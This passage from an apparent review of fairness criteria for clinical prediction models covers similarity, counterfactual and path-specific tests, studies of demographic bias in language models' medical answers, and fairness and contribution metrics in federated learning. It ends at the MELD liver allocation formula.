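Fleisher next objects that averaging the views of many judges of similarity cancels out random errors but not a prejudice that the judges share. Liu and colleagues give the example that Black people are undertreated because they are perceived to tolerate pain better. Doctors who believed this might judge a Black patient in severe pain to be similar to a White patient in moderate pain, and a distance based on their judgments would repeat the mistake. Fleisher suggests checking such distances with group metrics,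 which can reveal a bias that appears only in the aggregate.

Fleisher also argues that the definition is circular, because someone must know which differences may fairly count before they can build the distance. Two universities might both use race when they compare applicants, one because racism on campus harms Black students' results and the other to make up for unequal access to test preparation. Both could satisfy the condition, and the idea of similarity doesn't show which use of race is acceptable. Fleisher accepts that a distance can still be a useful record of moral judgments people have already made, and can help find decisions that break with them. That seems a reasonable role for it in medicine, where clinical guidelines already record many agreed judgments about which differences matter.

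The last objection is that some values can't be traded off on a single scale. Suppose a transplant team can't decide between a patient who would gain more years of life and one who is in more pain. If the two were equal, one extra month of life for the first patient would decide the choice in that patient's favor. If the team would still be undecided, the two were never equal, and no single number can represent how the team compares them. Fleisher concludes that no accurate distance exists for such decisions. Ranking patients without numbers would avoid the problem, but Fleisher notes that it would constrain the model's treatment of patients less. The objection is weaker for a model that only estimates the risk of one disease, because its predictions don't have to weigh pain against years of life.

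Fleisher adds that Johnson and Jordan have criticized a similar rule in law because it would forbid sharp cutoffs such as a minimum driving age. Fixed treatment thresholds in medicine would also break the rule.

### Too little detail or too much

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that individual criteria, like group criteria, don't truly treat people as individuals. Patients with identical records get the same score, even if one of them will fall ill and the other won't.

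More detailed records don't solve this. Räz proves that if no two people have identical data, and the distance between any two people is 1, every model satisfies the similarity condition. Genomes would be detailed enough to distinguish patients. Räz proposes an ideal called "Leibniz fairness", which specifies the right prediction for each person after weighing everything relevant. It leaves no room for manipulation, but a hospital couldn't run it as a test, and everything relevant would have to be weighed again for each new patient.

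Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, adds that data can't settle the choice of distance either. Several equally accurate models may rely on different patient characteristics and so imply different distances. Checking whether the model behind the distance is fair would require another distance. Eva prefers a group criterion, base rate tracking, which requires the gap between groups' average scores to equal the gap in prevalence. The clinic's model satisfies it because it is calibrated in both groups.

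Eva concedes that base rate tracking does not detect a swap of scores between a well-qualified and a poorly qualified person in the same group, but argues that error rates or calibration would reveal many such swaps. However, swapping the scores of two equally ill patients in the same group leaves all of these measures unchanged. A similarity criterion could still detect such a swap if its distance metric places the two patients close together.

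### How often researchers use it

*Algorithmic individual fairness and healthcare* (Anderson and Visweswaran, 2025) reviews 32 articles on individual fairness from all fields, found by searching four databases for work published between January 2013 and November 2024. Twenty-two aimed at consistency between similar people. Ten defined similarity by comparing a person with a counterfactual version of themselves, and six learned the distance from data. Only one article adjusted a model's predictions after training, and its method caused large disparities between groups.

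Only six of the 32 articles discussed health care. The review probably missed some relevant work because its search relied on the term "individual fairness" and close variants. Even so, its count is similar to that of Liu and colleagues, who found eight papers with similarity metrics among 467 clinical studies.

Three of the six articles applied a method to health data. Rahman and Purushotham did so with survival models. Zhou and colleagues estimated the age of fetal brains from magnetic resonance images and tried to make predictions consistent for common and rare ages. Jun and colleagues linked health records to patients' social circumstances to study deaths within 30 days among patients infected with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. Jun and colleagues did not describe their work as individual fairness, but Anderson and Visweswaran included it because it compared patients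 with similar characteristics at the start.

The other three papers were about ideas and opinions. Chien and colleagues argued that individual and counterfactual fairness suit clinical trials better than group fairness. Tal argued that doctors want to know what would happen to a patient under a different treatment, which most models don't predict. Cheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people about systems that predict child maltreatment, which is only loosely a health-care topic. Many were skeptical of comparing individuals, and one called it "tricky". More favored group fairness, but they disagreed about which group metric to use.

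## Counterfactual criteria: the same patient with one attribute changed

Similarity criteria need a measure of distance between patients, and medicine has no standard one. Counterfactual criteria compare a patient with an imagined version of the same patient whose sex, ethnicity or income is different, and require the same prediction for both. Researchers apply this idea in two ways that can give opposite results. The simpler test changes only the attribute in the patient's record, while the causal test also changes whatever the attribute would have affected.

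### Changing one entry in the record

The simpler test, called the edit test here, needs only the model and a patient's record. An evaluator changes "female" to "male" in the record, runs the model again and compares the two predictions. Gao and colleagues list it as "causal discrimination".

Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the Kidney Donor Profile Index, a calculator that the US organ transplant network used to judge donated kidneys. It fails a counterfactual test because changing only the donor's race from non-Black to Black raised the predicted risk of transplant failure. As a result, fewer kidneys from Black donors were eligible.

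A model that doesn't use the attribute automatically passes the edit test, because the edit changes none of its inputs. For such a model, the test adds nothing to unawareness and has the same weakness.

### Changing what the attribute affects

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed the causal test. The test relies on a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects and never form a loop. Each variable has an equation that gives its value from its causes, including unrecorded background factors.

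Suppose that a score for transplant urgency uses creatinine but not sex and therefore, like MELD, underestimates kidney damage in women. In the graph, one arrow runs from sex to creatinine and another from kidney damage to creatinine. With invented numbers, the equations are:

Creatinine = 0.7 + 0.2 (men only) + K

Urgency score = 10 × creatinine

K is the amount that kidney damage adds. A woman has a creatinine level of 1.1 mg/dL and therefore a score of 11. Kusner and colleagues test the score in three steps, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

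1. Infer the background factors from the record. Here K = 1.1 − 0.7 = 0.4.
2. Change the attribute from female to male.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. Creatinine becomes 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.3, and the score becomes 13.

She would have scored two points higher as a man with the same kidney damage, so the score violates counterfactual fairness. The edit test doesn't detect this because the score doesn't use sex.

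The formal criterion is:

P(D(a) = d | X = x, A = a) = P(D(a′) = d | X = x, A = a)

A is the sensitive attribute, a is the patient's actual value and a′ is any other possible value. X is the rest of the record. D(a′) is the prediction the model would have made if the attribute had been a′, and the equation must hold for every possible prediction d. Both sides describe the same real patient. They are probabilities because the record may not determine the background factors exactly.

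The hospital could repair the score by adding sex as an input and subtracting 0.2 from men's creatinine before multiplying by 10. Here are the woman's results under both scores:

| Score uses | Her actual score | After editing sex only | After the causal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 11 | 11 | 13 |
| Creatinine and sex | 11 | 9 | 11 |

The repaired score is counterfactually fair but fails the edit test, so a hospital that relied on the test would reject it and keep the unfair score. Kusner and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models in which the attribute affects an input but not the outcome. A score fitted to that input alone is counterfactually unfair, while one fitted to both the input and the attribute is fair.

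The repaired score gives a man with a creatinine level of 1.1 a result of 9 and a woman with the same level a result of 11. That is reasonable, because her kidney damage adds 0.4 to her creatinine and his adds only 0.2. Kusner and colleagues stress that comparing two people with the same recorded values is different from comparing one person with their own counterfactual.

### What the causal model has to assume

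We don't know the equation for creatinine in real patients. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a hospital uses emergency visits in the past six months to predict readmission within 30 days. Frailty leads to both visits and readmissions. One socioeconomic group also visits more often because its members lack insurance or a regular doctor, although they are no frailer than other patients. A model based on visits will overestimate their risk. A fair model would use frailty instead, but nobody has measured it.

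Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to proceed, each requiring stronger assumptions than the last. Developers can use only inputs that the attribute does not affect, but few medical measurements are unaffected by age or sex. They can assume that a hidden factor such as frailty exists and estimate its likely values from the record. Or they can assume a fixed equation for each input, as in the creatinine example, and use the part of the input that the attribute does not explain.

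Kusner and colleagues tested counterfactual fairness on the records of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. The root mean squared error (lower is better) was 0.873 for a model with all the data and 0.894 for one without race and sex. The counterfactually fair models were modestly less accurate, with errors of 0.929 using a hidden "knowledge" factor and 0.918 using fixed equations. When Kusner and colleagues checked the ordinary models for fairness, however, they assumed that their own causal model was correct.

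Experiments cannot fully confirm a causal model. Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of equations would fit the same data even if researchers could experiment on every variable, and they advise treating any causal model as provisional. Two hospitals with identical data could therefore use different causal models and disagree about whether the same score is fair.

### When the attribute affects the disease itself

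In the creatinine example, sex changes a measurement but not the illness. Sex often affects the illness too, as in multiple sclerosis. When an attribute affects the outcome, even a perfect prediction is counterfactually unfair, because changing the attribute would change the outcome and therefore the prediction.

Kusner and colleagues defend this result with cases of injustice. They argue that if prejudiced employers make some people more likely to default on a loan, a lender shouldn't hold that risk against them. This defense does not work for biological differences. A counterfactually fair model of multiple sclerosis would have to ignore the extra risk of being female, so it would tend to underestimate women's risk. Demographic parity also penalizes perfect models. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that it is nearly equivalent to counterfactual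 fairness, but *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this.

Gao and colleagues describe a criterion that avoids this problem, individual equalized counterfactual odds, which compares the two versions of a patient only if both would have the same outcome. For example, the predictions for a woman and her male counterpart must match if both or neither would develop multiple sclerosis, but may differ if only one would. Pfohl and colleagues used the criterion to evaluate models that predict long hospital stays and deaths, across gender, race and age. Applying the criterion requires estimating both the counterpart's test results and the counterpart's outcome, neither of which can be observed.

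In some criteria, the counterfactual is about the treatment. Counterfactual equalized odds requires that among patients who would have had the same outcome without treatment, the decision to treat doesn't depend on the group. Auditors could apply this to doctors' past decisions in health records, even if no model was involved. If doctors treated 60% of the men and 45% of the women who would have had a heart attack if untreated, the criterion would count this as unfair. But auditors would have to estimate what would have happened to treated patients without treatment, as in the calibration checks by Neher and Wolfson.

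Another criterion, counterfactual parity, holds for a population if changing everyone's attribute would leave the share of patients flagged the same. Kusner and colleagues warn that such averages can hide serious unfairness. If changing the attribute would give 100 patients a place at the clinic and take away the places of 100 others, the share flagged would stay the same, although the attribute decided the outcome for 200 people.

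### Allowed and forbidden routes

An attribute can affect a prediction by several routes, some of which may be acceptable. A path-specific criterion forbids only the unacceptable ones. In the subsidy example from Balakrishnan and colleagues, the government might let gender influence its decisions only through factors such as the citizen's health.

Suppose that a heart clinic's model gives points for a blood marker and for earlier visits to a cardiologist. Women tend to have higher levels of the marker for biological reasons, but doctors refer them to cardiologists less often. The hospital allows the biological route and forbids the one through access to care. These are the results for one woman:

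| | Points for marker | Points for visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As she is | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Both routes changed to male | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Only access to care changed to male | 6 | 7 | 13 |

The model satisfies ordinary counterfactual fairness for her because the two effects cancel, but the path-specific test shows that worse access to care lowered her score by three points.

The calculation follows the arrows from causes to effects. As *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) explains, it uses the changed attribute along the chosen routes and the patient's actual attribute everywhere else. If the chosen routes include every route from the attribute to the decision, the result is ordinary counterfactual fairness. According to *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018), the effect of a single route may be impossible to calculate if a relevant variable is missing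 from the data.

Someone also has to decide which routes to allow. Kusner and colleagues discuss the University of California, Berkeley, which in the 1970s rejected women more often than men. In their simplified version, this happened only because women applied to more competitive courses. They judge the gap acceptable if the choice of course was the applicant's own, even if cultural conditions influenced it. Someone who thinks those conditions matter would forbid this route, and the admissions data could not settle the disagreement.

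Similar disagreements arise in medicine. Liu and colleagues (2023) mention studies in Singapore that found worse breast cancer outcomes among Malaysian women than among other ethnic groups. Researchers found that these women were more hesitant, for cultural reasons, to seek examinations and treatment, which delayed diagnosis. Committees might disagree about whether this was a personal choice or a failure of the health service to reach them.

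The kidney calculator is a similar case. Later research suggested that genetic differences might justify the higher predicted risk for Black donors. Liu and colleagues recommend using the genetic factors in place of race. The model would then still account for the biological effect and would no longer apply a group average to donors who don't carry the relevant genes. But for most differences between ethnic groups, no one has identified a gene or other specific cause that could replace race.

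A hospital that reports a path-specific metric should also publish which causal paths it allowed and who chose them, because a different choice can change whether the model is judged fair.

### One vignette, many patients

Large language models have made the edit test much more popular. Researchers run a vignette, a short written case, through a model repeatedly, changing only the description of the patient.

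*Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 19 teaching cases for doctors, chosen because their lists of possible diagnoses should not depend on race or gender. The study ran each case 25 times for every combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. Changing the patient's gender, race or ethnicity still significantly changed GPT-4's ranking of the correct diagnosis in 7 of the 19 cases.

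In one case, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat caused by mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked mononucleosis first in every run when the patient was White, in 42 of 50 runs for Black men, and in 32 of 50 each for Hispanic and Asian men. In the other runs, it ranked gonorrhea of the throat first. Across all 19 cases, it recommended advanced imaging, such as a CT scan, 9% less often for Black patients than for White patients.

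In a separate heart case, run 200 times for each gender, GPT-4 rated a stress test as highly important in 71% of runs with a male patient and 58% of runs with a female patient. Zack and colleagues took the case from an earlier study of cardiologists, whose ratings of the stress test did not differ significantly by patient gender. The cardiologists did rate another test, angiography, as more useful for men.

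Not all the differences disadvantaged minorities. In other vignettes, GPT-4 was more likely to agree that a patient was exaggerating their pain if the patient was a White man. No group consistently got worse diagnoses across the 19 cases, so averaging over all of them could have hidden the differences within individual cases.

Biased associations between diseases and groups may explain some of these results. When Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to invent 1,000 patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common in people of African ancestry, 966 were Black. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* found that GPT-4 made 901 of 1,000 invented heart failure patients men, although about half of real patients are women.

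Later studies were much larger. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, used 500 emergency cases that another language model had written. Two doctors checked 200 of them. Each case had 24 versions, one without any social description and 23 with descriptions such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high-income". Nine models answered four questions about each version, which produced 432,000 answers. The table shows some of the significant changes from the version without a description:

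| Recommendation | Patient described as | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health assessment | Unhoused | GPT-4o | +73.3% |
| Mental health assessment | Transgender man | GPT-4o | +40.6% |
| Mental health assessment | Bisexual | Qwen-2-72B | +36.4% |
| Mental health assessment | Arab | Phi-3.5-mini | −8.2% |
| Higher level of care, such as admission | Unhoused | Phi-3.5-mini | +13.6% |
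| More extensive tests | High-income | Qwen-2-72B | +7.4% |
| Urgent treatment | Unhoused | Gemma-2-9B | +3.0% |

The effects on mental health assessments were large, but those on urgency were small. With all nine models combined, Black, Native American, unhoused and transgender patients had urgency scores 0.015 to 0.018 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, or fewer than two extra urgent ratings per 100 patients. Nine models, 23 descriptions and four questions make 828 comparisons, of which about 40 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. The largest effects, however, were far too strong to be due to chance.

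Omar and colleagues published an expanded study in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, it used 1,000 emergency cases with 32 patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million answers from nine models. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients, and that the main patterns survived correction for multiple comparisons. This ratio is hard to interpret without a baseline, since a sixfold rise could be from 1% to 6% or from 10% to 60%. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) describes two baselines, doctors' judgments and each model's own answers to the case with no patient background.

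*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models. One, Qwen, suggested transferring uninsured patients more often and rated women's need for pain medication lower. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, gave models 100 invented emergency cases, both in a neutral form and with 33 sociodemographic descriptions of the patient. They also examined the effect of clinical detail, which could show whether a label matters less when the model has more information about the patient.

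*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found that bias was common but included some studies that reported little or no racial bias, such as one of GPT-4 by Ito and colleagues. The models in the table, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, date from 2024 or earlier, and the size of these effects may be quite different in current models.

A changed answer is not always unfair. A doctor might reasonably admit an unhoused patient they would otherwise send home, because the patient has nowhere to recover. It is much harder to think of a medical reason to order more scans for a rich patient with the same symptoms. A language model's answers can also vary between runs of an identical vignette, so Zack and colleagues repeated each version 25 times. Omar and colleagues ran each version once in their 2024 study. Averages over 500 cases can show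 that a label has an effect, but a single changed answer can't show that the label caused the change.

### Phantom patients

Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that counterfactual fairness fits medicine poorly. Changing a patient's sex and leaving everything else the same may create a "phantom" who is unlikely to exist. This matters more for a patient, whose hormones, organs and test results depend on sex, than for a job applicant, whose qualifications could belong to either sex. Changing age can be just as unrealistic, because a 70-year-old with 40 years of high blood pressure can't become a 30-year-old with the same history.

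The objection holds for the edit test but not for the definition by Kusner and colleagues, in which everything that depends on sex changes with it. That is why the woman's creatinine rose from 1.1 to 1.3. Gao and colleagues also describe counterfactual fairness as holding all other variables constant, but in their readmission example only frailty stays constant and the number of emergency visits changes.

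The causal version produces a more plausible patient, but it derives the test results from equations that nobody can fully check. It is also of little use when the attribute affects almost everything in the record. For example, a causal graph can't produce a useful male counterpart for a woman with complications of pregnancy, because he would have no comparable illness.

The practical solution for the edit test is to choose suitable cases. Zack and colleagues, for example, left out lower abdominal pain because doctors should consider different diagnoses for women and men.

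### Can anyone change a patient's race?

Race raises a different doubt, because no one can assign a patient a different race the way a trial assigns a drug. It is also unclear what the change would include. A Black patient's White counterpart might have the same parents and address, or might have grown up in another neighborhood with other schools and doctors. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that applying counterfactual fairness requires first choosing which imagined worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one. This is similar to choosing a distance between patients, so the causal test shares some of the difficulty of similarity criteria.

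Kusner and colleagues reply that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They regard a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if all of them together are not. For example, researchers can randomize the names on job applications to change the race that an employer perceives. They also argue that if a person's race is a sensitive attribute, the race of that person's mother should be one too, because it is a cause of the person's race.

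The vignette experiments are similar to the example with names. Replacing "White" with "Black" in a text is a real intervention that anyone can repeat, so the doubt about changing race hardly affects them. But they measure only how a model responds to the label. If worse care has already left a patient with fewer tests and a later diagnosis, both versions of the vignette will contain the same incomplete history. The model can then give the same answer for both and still underestimate how ill the patient is because of that history.

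## Distributive criteria: how a limited good is shared

The result of a distributive criterion depends first on the good being shared. Of the 18 distributive papers that Liu and colleagues found, 13 used federated learning, where hospitals share the quality of the finished model or the credit for building it. A liver can go to only one patient, but many hospitals can use copies of the same model. Accuracy is limited only because adjusting a model to one hospital's patients can make it less accurate for another's.

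### 164 places for 410 patients

Suppose the clinic has room for 164 of the 410 flagged patients. The hospital decides how many places each group gets, then draws lots among the flagged patients in that group. Among the flagged patients, 160 of 240 in group A are ill, as are 80 of 170 in group B. On average, 100 places would therefore go to 67 ill patients if given to group A and 47 if given to group B.

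| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | Ill patients served in A | Ill patients served in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the most ill patients | 164 | 0 | 109 (55%) | 0 (0%) | 109 |
| Equal places | 82 | 82 | 55 (27%) | 39 (39%) | 93 |
| Maximin | 96 | 68 | 64 (32%) | 32 (32%) | 96 |

The percentages are shares of all ill patients in the group, including those the model missed. The numbers of patients are rounded averages.

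A hospital that only wants to reach as many ill people as possible gives every place to group A, because a flagged patient there is more likely to be ill. Splitting the places equally between the groups gives an ill patient in A a worse chance than one in B, because A has twice as many ill people, even though an equal split seems fairer.

Maximin requires a measure of how well off each group is. Here that is an ill patient's chance of getting a place. If A gets x places, the chances are:

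Group A: x × (160 / 240) / 200 = x / 300

Group B: (164 − x) × (80 / 170) / 100 = (164 − x) / 212.5

Moving a place from one group to the other raises one chance and lowers the other, so the lower chance is highest when the two are equal, at x = 96. Under maximin, 13 fewer ill patients get a place than if A received every place, but 32 ill patients in B get one instead of none.

A single lottery among all 410 flagged patients would give the same result, because 40% of 240 is 96 and 40% of 170 is 68. The results match only because the model has the same sensitivity in both groups. If it had flagged 60 of B's ill patients, along with the same 90 healthy ones, maximin would give flagged patients a 50% chance of a place in B and a 37% chance in A. But the extra places would go to flagged members of group B, and the ill patients the model missed would still get none.

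The result also depends on how the hospital measures "well off". Suppose it uses the share of each group that is free of the disease, which is 80% in A and 90% in B. If the clinic cures half of the ill patients it takes, giving all 164 places to A would raise A's share only to about 85%. Group A would still be worse off than B, so maximin would now give A every place.

Applying maximin to individuals changes the division again. The model flagged none of the 60 ill patients who scored 10%, so they have no chance of a place. To give every ill patient the same chance, the hospital would have to draw lots among all 1,010 people with a score above zero. Each would have a 16% chance, and only 49 ill patients would get a place.

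Drawing lots among flagged patients also ignores their risk scores. If the hospital drew lots only among the 190 patients who scored 80%, it would serve 131 ill patients, which is 55% of those in A and 21% of those in B. Maximin can use scores too. Giving 97 places to the highest scorers in A and 67 to those in B would serve 116 ill patients, or 39% in each group. This is 15 fewer than the maximum, but both groups do better than under maximin by lot.

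### Equal accuracy at every hospital

In federated learning, a server sends the same model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own patients and returns the updated parameters, the numbers that define the model. The server averages the parameters, sends the result back and repeats the cycle. The standard method, federated averaging, weights each hospital by the size of its dataset:

Shared parameters = Σ (patients at hospital i / all patients) × parameters from hospital i

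A hospital with 9,000 scans has nine times as much influence on the shared model as one with 1,000. If the smaller hospital has unusual patients or a different scanner, the model may work poorly there.

Variance-based metrics measure how unevenly the model performs across K hospitals:

Variance = (1 / K) × Σ (accuracy at hospital k − average accuracy)²

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is easier to read because it is in the same units as accuracy. *ATR-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for federated learning, uses it to compare accuracy across different sources of data. Researchers can put loss, the error that training tries to minimize, in place of accuracy. In both cases 0 means perfect equality, which is not always desirable:

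| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 85% | 85% | 85% | 65% | 80% | 8.7 points |
| Model Y | 65% | 65% | 65% | 85% | 70% | 8.7 points |
| Model Z | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0 points |

Model Z has a perfect result, but no hospital does better with it than with model X, and three do much worse. Models X and Y have the same standard deviation, although one leaves a single hospital behind and the other leaves three. The formula also gives every hospital equal weight, whether it treats 500 patients or 50,000.

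Researchers therefore usually report the average as well. *Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation* (2023) describes the goal as lowering the variance while maintaining average performance. When its models outlined the prostate on magnetic resonance images, the methods that performed more equally across hospitals than federated averaging were also more accurate.

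For a medical experiment with more detail, Darzi, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Heterogeneity in Medical Federated learning via Aligning Vision Transformers*, used 1,190 lung CT images from 110 cases in Iraq. The model had to sort the images into normal, benign and malignant. Darzi and colleagues divided them among ten simulated hospitals and varied how much the hospitals' data differed. Their method adds a penalty during training if a hospital's own version of the model drifts too far from the shared one. The table shows average accuracy after five rounds of training, for four of the seven settings:

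| Similarity of the hospitals' data (0.1 is lowest) | Each hospital alone | Federated averaging | Method with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 62% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 80% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 80% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 55% | 85% | 84% |

The method with the penalty was the most accurate in five of the seven settings. Darzi and colleagues judged fairness by the range of accuracy across the ten hospitals, counting a narrower range as fairer. They chart these ranges but give no variances, so the results describe the average hospital much better than the spread. The ten hospitals also came from a single dataset, with about 119 images each, and real hospitals would differ in more ways.

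Darzi and colleagues also tested giving every hospital equal influence. With eight hospitals, their method reached 84% accuracy when the server weighted hospitals by size and 69% when it weighted them equally. This suggests that giving small hospitals an equal say substantially lowers accuracy, but part of the difference may come from how the researchers averaged the accuracies. The result for hospitals training alone also changed, from 21% to 26%, although the server had nothing to weight in that case.

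In *Unified fair federated learning for digital healthcare*, Zhang, Shuai and colleagues (2023) aimed for consistent performance across several kinds of subpopulation at once. They tested their method on four health-care tasks and report accuracy comparable with that of existing methods.

### Returns in proportion to contributions

Reward-based metrics start from a different idea, that hospitals should get back what they put in. Balakrishnan and colleagues express equity theory as a ratio that should be the same for everyone:

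Reward of i / contribution of i = reward of j / contribution of j

Sharing in proportion to contribution works well for money. If three hospitals contribute 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 scans to a model that earns $80,000, they should get $10,000, $20,000 and $50,000. It can't work for accuracy. If the hospital with 5,000 scans got a model that was 90% accurate, the one with 1,000 scans would have to get one that was 18% accurate.

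A looser measure comes from Lyu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *How to Democratise and Protect AI*, who calculate the correlation between contributions and rewards:

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / [(n − 1) × sₓ × s_y]

xᵢ is the contribution of hospital i, yᵢ is the accuracy of its final model, and n is the number of hospitals. The bars mark averages, and the two s terms are standard deviations. The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that accuracy rises linearly with contribution. Lyu and colleagues measure contribution by the accuracy a participant can reach alone and, in some tests, by how much it is willing to share.

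The system works like a market in which participants earn tokens by uploading model updates and spend them on updates from others. Each participant downloads more from those whose updates have improved its own model's accuracy, so participants end up with different models.

One of their tests used records of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. They divided the records among 4 to 50 simulated participants. The correlations in the table come from the test in which participants had different amounts of data:

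| Participants | Accuracy alone | Accuracy, ordinary joint training | Accuracy, token system | Correlation, ordinary joint training | Correlation, token system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53.5% | 65.6% | 63.4% | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 53.7% | 69.5% | 67.6% | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 53.9% | 74.7% | 72.4% | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 54.0% | 77.1% | 74.6% | −0.18 | 0.67 |

The token system rewarded contributors, but its accuracy was two to three points lower than that of ordinary joint training. It isn't clear how much of the difference came from the rewards, because the system also added random noise to protect patients' privacy and ordinary training did not.

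Lyu and colleagues count the low correlations of ordinary joint training as poor fairness. But a correlation near zero is likely if every participant gets almost the same model, and a variance-based metric would count that as good. The survey *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (2026) lists the two ideas separately, as "contribution fairness" and "performance distribution fairness". A system can hardly do well on both when hospitals contribute different amounts.

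Correlation also ignores the size of the differences in accuracy. Suppose three hospitals contribute 1, 2 and 3 units of data. Accuracies of 70.0%, 70.1% and 70.2% give a correlation of 1, and so do accuracies of 50%, 70% and 90%.

### Measuring a contribution

All reward-based metrics need a figure for what each hospital contributed, and different methods can give very different figures. Suppose hospitals 1 and 2 each have 5,000 scans of similar adults, and hospital 3 has 500 scans of children. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on a test set that includes both adults and children. Training on different combinations of hospitals gives:

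| Hospitals that take part | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 alone, or 2 alone | 70% |
| 3 alone | 60% |
| 1 and 2 | 72% |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 80% |
| All three | 82% |

A leave-one-out calculation measures how much accuracy falls if one hospital leaves. The loss is 2 points each for hospitals 1 and 2, and 10 points for hospital 3. Hospitals 1 and 2 each look dispensable only because the other can stand in for it.

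The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this problem by averaging a hospital's effect over every order in which the hospitals could join. *ATR-Bench* gives this formula for M hospitals, leaving out a scaling constant:

Value of i = (1 / M) × Σ [accuracy(S with i) − accuracy(S)] / (number of groups of the same size as S)

The sum runs over every group S of the other hospitals, including the empty group. Hospital 1 adds 20 points if it joins first. If it joins second, it adds 2 points after hospital 2 or 20 after hospital 3, an average of 11. If it joins last, it adds 2. Its value is (20 + 11 + 2) / 3 = 11 points. Hospital 2 also gets 11, and hospital 3 gets 10 because it adds 10 points in any position. The three values add up to 32 points, which equals the gain from 50% to 82%.

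If the hospitals divided a payment by each measure, their shares would be:

| Measure of contribution | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of dataset | 48% | 48% | 5% |
| Accuracy when training alone | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Leave-one-out | 14% | 14% | 71% |
| Shapley value | 34% | 34% | 31% |

The children's hospital could get anything from 5% to 71% of the money, depending on how contribution is measured. This choice also matters in published work. The 2023 study of prostate images used leave-one-out results as the "ground truth" for checking its estimates of contribution, so it may have undervalued hospitals with similar patients.

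Calculating the Shapley value exactly for ten hospitals requires training a model on each of 1,023 combinations, so researchers usually approximate it. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) used an approximation to measure contributions to three things besides accuracy: tolerance of noisy data, resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, and demographic parity. No participant did best on all three, and the three were largely independent. A hospital that adds little accuracy might therefore still make the model fairer, and a payment based on accuracy would not reward that.

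### Should patients pay for their hospital's small dataset?

The main argument for unequal rewards is that equal ones encourage free-riding. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, two honest participants have their own models, which are 90% and 80% accurate, and a third participant has no data. In ordinary joint training, all three get the same final model. Collecting and labeling data is expensive, so the honest participants might decide not to take part, which would leave everyone worse off.

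If the reward is a more accurate model, however, a hospital's smaller contribution disadvantages its patients, who had no say in how many images it uploaded. Small and poor hospitals are likely to have less data to offer, so the rule could give worse predictions to people who already have worse care. Because copying a model is nearly free, withholding the better version does not leave more for anyone else.

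In Lyu and colleagues' system, a participant also has to leave if most of the others give it a credibility score below two thirds of an equal share. The rule is meant to remove cheats, but Lyu and colleagues accept that it could also exclude an honest participant with little data or very different patients. The children's hospital in the example might be at risk, although its data are the hardest to replace.

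*Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) connects this dispute to theories of justice. Under a desert-based theory, people should receive goods according to their effort or contribution, so hospitals with better data deserve better performance. Other theories support good performance for hospitals with poor data. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a maximin approach, in which developers improve results for the participants for whom the model performs worst.

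In the diabetes experiment, every participant did better than when working alone, since even the token system raised accuracy from 54% to at least 63%. Unequal rewards are therefore reasonable if the alternative is no joint model. But hospitals can also reward each other with money, public credit or a say in the next project, and still give every patient the best model available. That seems better for medicine wherever someone is willing to pay for it.

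### Livers

The US transplant system offers donated livers largely according to the MELD score, which estimates how likely a patient is to die within three months without a transplant. Putting the sickest patient first is a form of maximin applied to individuals, because the next liver goes to the person who is worst off. If the score underestimates how sick some patients are, the rule is unfair to them.

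The original score used three blood tests: bilirubin (a waste product that the liver removes), INR (a measure of how slowly blood clots) and creatinine:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

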